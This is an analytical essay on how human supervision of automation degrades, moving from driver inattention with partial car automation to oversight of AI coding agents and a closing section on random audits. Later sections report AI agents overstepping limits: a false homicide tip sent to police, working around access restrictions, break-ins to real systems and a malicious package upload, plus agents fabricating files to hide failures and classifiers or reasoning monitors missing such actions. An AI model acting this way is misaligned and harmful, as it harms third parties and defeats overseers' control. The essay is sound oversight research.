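Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in its lane. The researchers recorded when drivers handled phones or other electronics and when they took both hands off the wheel. Drivers did these things more the longer they used Pilot Assist. With cruise control alone, they were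 no more disengaged than in manual driving. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of the trial, reports that drivers showed little difference between the modes when they first got the cars. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 29 drivers in three groups. The 10 drivers in Group A came from the earlier trial, and the other 19 were new. Analysts watched video of highway driving and noted whether the driver was using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for something. The table shows the share of driving time that drivers spent on any of these.

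| | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

The results for Groups A and B fit the loop. In the first two weeks, drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, presumably because they didn't trust it yet. By the last two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled, and they were more distracted with it than without it.

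However, these changes come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Nearly all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, and the group's use of phones and other electronics fell. In group A, the overall rise could be due to chance, although the increase in driving with both hands off the wheel, from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time, was statistically significant. The mix of drivers may also have changed. Reagan and colleagues think that some people tried the system cautiously and then decided not to use it. If the most careful drivers gave it up, average distraction would rise without any individual becoming less attentive.

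Group C provides much more data and a different result. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist in both halves of the month, roughly twice as often as when they drove manually. Their attention may have declined during the first few trips, which a two-week average would hide, or they may never have paid much attention with the system on. The researchers had recruited this group differently, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, while earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Either change could help explain why these drivers were distracted from the start. Volvo had also made the car's reminders to hold the wheel more urgent, though that seems unlikely to have increased distraction.

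Other evidence doesn't fit the loop at all. Reagan and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, even after six weeks of practice. If the drivers had stopped monitoring the system, their workload should have been lower. Together, the trials are good evidence that drivers pay less attention with partial automation, but weaker evidence that their attention keeps falling as they gain experience.

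### What drivers learn from warnings

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with warnings. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these warnings during a month with a Tesla Model 3. Tesla's system, Autopilot, checked for hands on the wheel by sensing small turning forces. If it sensed none, it flashed a message, then added one beep and then two. If the driver still didn't respond, it slowed the car and turned off automated steering for the rest of the trip.

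Mueller and colleagues analysed 3,858 warnings from 1,233 trips. Over the month, drivers responded to warnings faster, and fewer warnings escalated. Drivers also looked away from the road more, spent more time on other activities, and triggered more first warnings. The researchers conclude that drivers had learned how the warnings worked and when they could ignore the road without being locked out. Lockouts happened 16 times in all and became less frequent as the month went on.

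The study had no comparison group, but it provides better evidence of declining attention than the Volvo trials because the drivers kept using the system and the researchers observed so many episodes. It also shows how the choice of measure can hide the decline. The number of first warnings and the video both indicated that the drivers were becoming less careful, but anyone who judged them by lockouts or escalated warnings would have concluded the opposite.

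In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Autopilot's safeguards didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's software update added more prominent warnings and further checks on drivers. Crashes continued, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was sufficient. The update may still have made crashes less frequent, but to find out, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on before and after it. Mueller's study doesn't show whether the update helped, because its cars ran software from 2021 and 2022.

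### The Autopilot and BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB has investigated fatal crashes with partial automation since 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reviews these cases. In every one, investigators had listed inattention or distraction from overreliance on automation among the probable causes. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone.

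The new findings in the 2026 report concern BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In February and March 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary cars at more than 70 miles per hour, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked before impact.

BlueCruise uses a camera to follow the driver's eyes, which should be a better guide to attention than force on the steering wheel. It warns drivers when they have looked away from the road for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. The driver in San Antonio was looking for directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds and received two warnings. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road three times, for one second in total. The system rated him as attentive throughout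 those five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

In Philadelphia, the system also recorded that the driver was looking ahead, but its camera had taken a picture of her holding what appeared to be a phone. Investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently classified this as looking through the windshield. (The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking and was travelling at about 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone, so overreliance was only one of several causes.)

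Ford's attention data therefore wrongly showed no lapses in the last seconds before both crashes. NTSB investigators recommended that Ford's system add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object in front of it.

It is harder to say whether the drivers' attention had declined with experience. The San Antonio driver had bought the car new, driven it for more than 11,000 miles and understood how BlueCruise worked. The NTSB attributed his behaviour to overreliance and complacency, but the car had stored only a few seconds of eye-tracking data, and nobody knows whether he was more attentive when the car was new.

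He had also learned little from experience about the situation that caused the crash. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 miles per hour, because the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual doesn't mention this. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the current generation to react in conditions like these. A driver can use adaptive cruise control in moving traffic for thousands of miles, and have good reason to trust it there, without learning how it handles a stopped car at night.

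### Crashes missing from the record

A manufacturer may not hear about a fatal crash involving one of its cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when staff saw the driver's post on an online forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it. The cars could send driving data to Ford, but Ford hadn't set them up to report that an airbag had gone off.

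NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was on shortly beforehand, but manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data that the cars sent automatically, while Ford learned of at most two of its 35 that way.

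Tesla's count is by far the highest at least partly because Tesla detects more of its crashes, so these counts shouldn't be read as a safety ranking. Even without the automatic data, Tesla would have had about 415 incidents to report, more than four times as many as any other manufacturer. Tesla drivers may use the system more, or crash more often when they do. The reports don't show which, because they don't include the number of miles people drove with the system on. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require manufacturers to report those miles, and in 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation as not acceptably fulfilled.

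The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably undercounts these crashes. It recommended that new cars with partial automation automatically notify the manufacturer after a crash that NHTSA needs to know about. If Ford added this feature, its reported crash count would probably rise even if its cars became no more dangerous, so a manufacturer that cares about its reputation has a reason not to add it.

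Even when a crash is publicly known, it can be unclear whether to count it against the automation. The NTSB noted that without Ford's help, investigators couldn't have established that BlueCruise was on, because no federal rule requires cars to record this. In June 2026, NHTSA opened a special investigation into a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (ABC News, 2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature. *Tödlicher Tesla-Unfall in Houston* (Felber, 2026) reported conflicting accounts of Autopilot's role, including Elon Musk's denial that it had contributed.

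### Has automation reduced accidents anyway?

People can monitor automation badly and still be safer with it. Jets with highly automated flight decks have had fewer fatal accidents per flight than earlier generations. Automation doesn't explain all of that improvement, because newer aircraft also have more reliable engines and better warnings about terrain and other traffic. Still, any harm from poor monitoring has been too small to cancel these gains.

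Whether automation reduces car crashes seems to depend on the kind of automation. The NTSB cites several studies in which forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduced crashes. With these systems, the driver drives and the system steps in when the driver fails to react, so nobody has to monitor a machine. With partial automation, the system drives and the driver has to monitor it and step in when it fails, and researchers haven't found a similar benefit. The NTSB describes a 2024 IIHS study in which Nissans and BMWs with partial automation didn't have lower crash rates than the same or similar models with only crash avoidance systems.

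That study doesn't show that partial automation is useless or harmless. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. The comparison also included driving with the system off, so an effect that occurs only while it is on would be hard to find in overall crash rates. In the Volvo trials, drivers had both Pilot Assist and cruise control off for more than three-fifths of their time on highways.

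Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether partial automation makes drivers safer. A distracted driver should be safer if the car can steer and brake, but nobody has demonstrated this, and the same support seems to make drivers more distracted. Group C's drivers were distracted about twice as often with Pilot Assist as without it. If attentive driving is equally safe either way, the system would have to halve the added risk of each distracted minute for overall risk to stay the same.

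## Evidence from people supervising AI agents

A company that sells an AI agent can log every approval and interruption, whereas researchers had to film drivers to learn how closely they watched the road. Much of the available data concerns Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original set-up, it asks for permission before many actions, which gives the user a chance to review each one before it takes effect. The logs therefore show how often people check and how that changes with experience, but not how well they check.

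### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's researchers analysed millions of interactions with its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent partway through about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

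These figures may mean that people supervise less as they come to trust the agent, but Anthropic thinks they supervise differently instead. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt when they see it going wrong.

The interruptions are good evidence that experienced users still monitor the agent, but they don't show how much those users miss. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users may also be setting the agent more ambitious tasks, which would give them more to interrupt. If the agent went wrong in 10% of a beginner's turns and 30% of an experienced user's, and every interruption was justified, the beginner would stop half of the bad turns and the experienced user less than a third. Those error rates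 are invented, but without real ones, the interruption rate can't show whether experienced users catch a larger or smaller share of the agent's mistakes than beginners do.

Anthropic takes the rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but also notes that Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some users may just have been slow to change a setting they never liked. Warier users may also have stopped using the product long before 750 sessions, as some cautious drivers may have done in the Volvo trials.

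Users can also correct the agent after it finishes. In the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents in everyday use, people interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they divided the coding with the agent. They corrected the agent after a turn more often than they interrupted it, and did so frequently even in "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave the code writing to the agent. The auto-approval and interruption rates don't include these later corrections. A developer who lets the agent run and then reads the result closely may check more than one who clicks through many approval prompts.

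### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that many were probably clicking by reflex. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that an automated check should replace most of the permission prompts.

Careful reviewers would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine, and most commands in a coding session are routine. The contrast with plans suggests that people check some requests more closely than others, but preference could also contribute to it. A user may reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

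Users' settings are clearer evidence that they wanted fewer prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules let any Python or JavaScript program run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

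If people exempt routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, and careful users should reject more of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reported a 93% approval rate. If both posts counted prompts in the same way, rejections instead fell from 7% to 3%. The agent may have improved in the meantime, so the fall could reflect better commands, less attentive users or both. IMDA treats a low override rate as a possible warning because of the same ambiguity.

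### The planted-command experiment

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then tested auto mode, its automated check, on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%.

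| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a person review the commands that auto mode allowed would have helped very little in this experiment. Testers caught 6 of those 116 commands, which raises the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 17 if they had done as well on those commands as on the rest. The commands that auto mode missed were evidently harder for people to recognise too.

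Testers also caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users reject about 3% of all prompts, so by that point the testers were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users are to refuse an ordinary one. The decline fits the fatigue and learned carelessness described earlier, and people's tendency to miss rare targets more often. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

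The testers had little reason to care what the command would do, because they weren't working on their own code and a deleted database in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. By the rule from the section on sensible checking, approving everything could have been a reasonable way to finish the job. Developers with their own work at stake may do better, or they may do worse because nobody is evaluating them and they see dangerous commands less often than once per session. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in ordinary use, but it's low enough to show that an approval doesn't prove someone judged the command safe.

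Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run this comparison, because users get more done when the agent doesn't stop to ask, and the company was about to make auto mode the default. It commissioned outside tests of auto mode, but these measured the software and provide no second estimate of how people perform. In one, the AI safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions, and after improvements the classifier missed 7% of them.

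The comparison from real use has a more serious weakness, because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Anthropic took these sessions from May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

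Those are shares of flagged sessions, but users need to know the share of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would turn up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. People also choose the mode to suit the job. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may include more work in which a mistake does serious damage.

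### When software takes over the approvals

In auto mode, a language model called the classifier decides whether to block each of the agent's actions. It looks for actions that are destructive or irreversible, that reach outside the user's environment, or that go beyond what the user authorised. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

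The classifier always checks every action that reaches it, which removes the part of the trust loop in which a good record leads to fewer checks. In the planted-command experiment, its block rate also didn't change with session length. The record still depends on the classifier's detection probability, which is hard to estimate from the log.

Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and that version missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, much as the evaluation of a scan leaves out patients who didn't have a biopsy.

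In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This kind of mistake will recur whenever users phrase requests that way, and more checks by the same classifier won't catch it.

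The number of blocked actions is also a poor measure of errors. In the early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If it screened a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, it would block 83 of the dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, and let 17 dangerous ones through. A manager reading the log would see about 4,083 blocks, nearly all of them false alarms, and no record of the 17 misses.

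At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 classified actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so Gusto's figure could arise even if none of the blocked actions were dangerous. Someone would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to see how many were dangerous, and a sample of the allowed ones to estimate how many dangerous actions the classifier missed.

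After the switch, users no longer get prompts to approve or reject, so an organisation can't compute the acceptance rate that the Cloud Security Alliance would use to decide on promotion. Because the testers caught so little, losing that rate matters less than the risk that managers will treat the classifier's record as a measure of the agent's work in general. The classifier only checks whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, so an agent that calculated every customer's refund incorrectly would have a clean record. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, because people can review them later.

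### How closely people review the code

Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it submit about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers get no extra time, each pull request receives less attention. None of the figures so far measures how thoroughly people read agent-written code, but a laboratory study gives some idea of where reviews fail.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, which made an automatic test fail with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two the code passed the test but had a silent defect. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and they handed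 in the work when they were satisfied.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which results were available. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in these 43 tasks as in the ones where they fixed the defect.

Hardly anyone had skipped the review, as a breakdown of the 71 tasks makes clear:

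| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required test | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Many participants asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for, which appears in a log as a review but is unlikely to find much. The five participants who saw the evidence but missed its meaning resemble the students in the life-support simulation who opened the right displays but didn't take in the readings.

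The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they got it right than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 on those they got wrong, although some of the difference must be time spent making the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people.

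The researchers first interviewed 12 other AI users, whose answers suggest that people outside the laboratory often check less closely. One admitted to looking through little of an agent's work as long as the result seemed to function. This is a reasonable way to find visible errors, but it cannot find silent ones.

When a silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%), a rate that two more repairs would have tripled. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success can undo this. They call the evidence suggestive because all 11 tasks came from six people.

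Participants fixed roughly four in ten silent defects that came before any visible failure in the same round. If their alertness had merely worn off, their fix rate should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9%. Chance, or the order in which those six people did the tasks, probably explains some of the gap. In Reichenbach's experiment, by contrast, students who saw an early failure kept checking carefully for the whole session.

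Feedback seems to have had a more lasting effect. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely than before to do extra checking, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Even the 51% comes from a session in which two-thirds of the agent's work was faulty, and reviewers of a good agent would have far fewer faults to keep them alert.

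### When approvals train the agent

In the trust loop described so far, only people's behaviour changes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the agent can change as well. Their position paper begins with familiar worries, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer": agents produce more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can follow, users tire of approving them, and people who delegate a task gradually lose the skill to judge it.

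Developers often train language models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond. A tired user might accept a doubtful plan that an alert user would refuse, because the explanation reads well. If developers count approvals from tired and alert users equally as success, training can favour plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and few awkward details. Those plans are harder to review critically, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence that the plans are sound.

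The record can become misleading in this way even if reviewers don't get any more tired. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors a month, of which users catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Users find 50 of the 100 errors. Training on their corrections then removes 40 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The agent now makes 60 errors a month, 40% fewer than before, but users find only 14, which is 72% fewer. The agent's record improves more than the agent does because most of the remaining errors are the kind users miss.

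Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, but the evidence covers only parts of it. They cite research in which users preferred chatbots that flattered them, and other work in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. None of the studies they discuss followed an agent through the whole cycle of careless approvals, retraining and more careless approvals. Evidence that supervising agents wears down people's ability is also limited. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than those who rarely did. But the study had only 36 participants and did not measure them over time, so it could easily have missed a real decline.

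The paper also responds to the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It points out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it is a better argument for giving users fewer, better-chosen decisions than for constant supervision. Several of the paper's remedies go in that direction, such as letting software check whatever requires no judgement, grouping related actions into one review, and having users write down their own view before they see the agent's. The paper also proposes rotating reviewers, having people regularly do the work without AI, and making sure that whoever approves an agent's output doesn't benefit from approving it.

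One proposal for detecting failing attention is to watch whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Its proponents acknowledge that this amounts to workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value when it becomes a target. A reviewer who knows that the company times reviews can leave the window open and do something else.

### Errors found months later

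Agents are easier to study than cars and ships in one way, because they usually leave a full transcript of what they did. An organisation can check it later for errors that everyone missed at the time.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms.

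The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam marking kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it also meant that nobody at the receiving end had a reason to complain. The tip was a silent error for those 81 days, even though it was submitted through a public website and two organisations had a copy.

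Anthropic disclosed the tip and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

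A more serious set of incidents shows how much the number of known errors can depend on how people search for them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August only because they were collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. It included a fourth break-in, from January.

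Anyone who checked the record between February and July to decide how far to trust these models would have found no such incident for January. The models had already done whatever they did that month, and the number of known break-ins changed because people looked harder. In a reliability record, the counts for recent months are therefore more likely to change than those for older months, which people have searched more thoroughly.

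Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of a search. A method that detects only half of cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the investigators already knew what these four looked like. Because the search concerned severe cases, its result also didn't rule out lesser ones, such as the false tip that Anthropic disclosed a month later.

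Automated reviewers can also misjudge what they find. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three original incidents. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed this, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the model's reasoning, would have blocked two of the three incidents.

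Anthropic's staff had at first made a similar mistake. In July, they described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. After further experiments, they concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real, and reclassified the behaviour as a fault in the models. All three incidents were already on record, but the reclassification meant that they counted against Claude rather than mainly against the people who had set up the tests.

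## Random audits that keep the record informative

Anthropic's first scan of its old transcripts found three break-ins and missed a fourth, and staff could not tell from the results how many the scan had missed. An organisation can estimate how often an agent fails by choosing some of the agent's tasks at random and reviewing them thoroughly. The sample can be small, because it differs from the rest of the work only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

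Many hasty checks are a poor substitute for fewer careful ones. Suppose auditors who read each invoice closely find between 80% and 100% of faults, while clerks who glance at them find between 10% and 60%. If both groups find a fault in 0.8% of the invoices they check, then before allowing for chance, the auditors' results imply a true error rate between 0.8% and 1%, and the clerks' results imply one between 1.3% and 8%. Having the clerks glance at ten times as many invoices would reduce the effect of chance but would not narrow their range.

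Hand-picking which invoices to check brings back verification bias, and correcting for it requires assumptions about why clerks opened some invoices and not others. Choosing the invoices at random makes those assumptions unnecessary.

### How to run one

The company starts with a complete list of the month's invoices, including those the agent rejected, passed to a person or never finished. If the list comes from the payment log, an invoice the agent lost can't be sampled.

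The company then sets each invoice's chance of selection. The chances can differ, but none can be zero. The company has to record them because it will need them to calculate the error rate.

A computer draws the sample after the agent has finished the work and the clerks have done their usual reviews, so that nobody can take extra care over the chosen invoices. Auditors can't swap an awkward invoice for an easier one. An invoice stays in the sample even if its paperwork is missing, since that may be a sign of trouble.

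The auditors compare each invoice with evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the supplier's own statement, the signed delivery note and the bank's records. The officers of the Royal Majesty checked their position every hour against the same receiver that was misleading the autopilot, and no number of such checks would have helped. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), prepares its random audits by gathering data from its own files and from third parties, as GAO's *Tax Administration* describes. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

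Some invoices will remain doubtful even after a thorough review. In *Improving the IRS National Research Program*, Steuerle proposes that tax auditors report such cases separately. For example, they might find that taxpayers misreported 5% of a deduction, confirm that 80% was accurate, and be unable to verify the other 15%. If a company counted unverifiable invoices as correct, its audit would repeat the mistake of treating unchecked work as error-free.

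Finally, the company keeps the audit results separate from errors found in other ways, such as through a supplier's complaint, because including those errors would inflate the estimate.

### How many audits

A modest goal is a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the true error rate is p. This takes about 3 / (p × d) audits, where d is now the probability that an auditor detects an error, by the same arithmetic as the limit for a clean month. If the error rate is 1% and auditors detect 80% of the errors they check, that is 375 audits.

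Because this formula doesn't include the total number of invoices, the company needs about 375 audits whether the agent handles 10,000 invoices a month or a million. As the workload grows, the company can audit a smaller share of invoices and still estimate the error rate just as precisely.

Finding one error takes far fewer audits than measuring the error rate. With 375 audits, the auditors would find three errors on average, but they could easily find one or five. To estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, they would need about 1,500 audits even if they never missed a fault. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that, for a given relative precision, the number of reviews needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors therefore needs ten times as many audits.

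Because an AI agent may handle the same task differently each time, auditing one run of each kind of task isn't enough. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of office tasks such as reassigning a support case or correcting a contract price. On one task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, eight runs have a 34% chance of showing no damage. Many of the other tasks had only eight runs, all without damage, so their damage rates could still be as high as 37%.

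### Auditing some tasks more often than others

Most companies will want to audit risky work more heavily. Suppose the invoice company classes 500 of its 10,000 invoices as high-risk because the payment is large or the supplier is new. It audits 200 of these and 300 of the other 9,500. For simplicity, assume the auditors catch every error in the invoices they check.

| | High-risk invoices | Other invoices |
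|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |
| Audited | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of selection | 40% | 3.2% |
| Found faulty | 8 | 3 |
| Invoices that each audited one stands for | 2.5 | 31.7 |
| Estimated errors | 20 | 95 |

The estimate is 115 errors, or 1.15% of all invoices. Pooling the audits would give 11 errors in 500 audits, or 2.2%, which is almost twice as high because high-risk invoices make up 40% of the audits but only 5% of all invoices.

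The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952. It divides each fault by its invoice's chance of selection, as Gibbs and colleagues' system does. Medical researchers use the same weights to correct for verification bias, but they usually have to estimate each patient's chance of verification with a statistical model, as Arifin and Yusof explain. The invoice company doesn't have to estimate the chances because it set them itself.

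The estimate of 115 is still very uncertain. Its standard error is about 54, so the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 9 to 221, but that formula is unreliable when one group has only three faults. A method designed for small counts puts the errors among the ordinary invoices alone between about 20 and 275, so the overall error rate is probably between 0.4% and 3%. One more fault among those 300 audits would have added 32 errors to the estimate. If the auditors caught only 80% of faults, the company would have to divide the estimate by 0.8, which raises it to 144.

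Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary invoices, so the company audited too many of the risky ones for measuring the overall rate. If the company had picked all 500 invoices at random from the full list, the standard error would have been about 46 instead of 54, but the auditors would have found about six faults on average instead of 11. A company has to decide how much precision it will give up to catch more faults.

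In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the estimate of its accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when every group received the same number of checks, and by 2.5 points when larger groups received more. Models' stated confidence was often far too high, but this didn't bias the estimates because the researchers used it only to form the groups and then sampled at random within each one. The invoice company could use its agent's "uncertain" marks to form groups in the same way, even if the marks are unreliable.

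Some organisations care more about stopping errors than about measuring them. Gibbs and colleagues designed their system to stop errors. It sends an expert as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of AI errors that escape review below a limit the user sets.

### Combining AI grades with human audits

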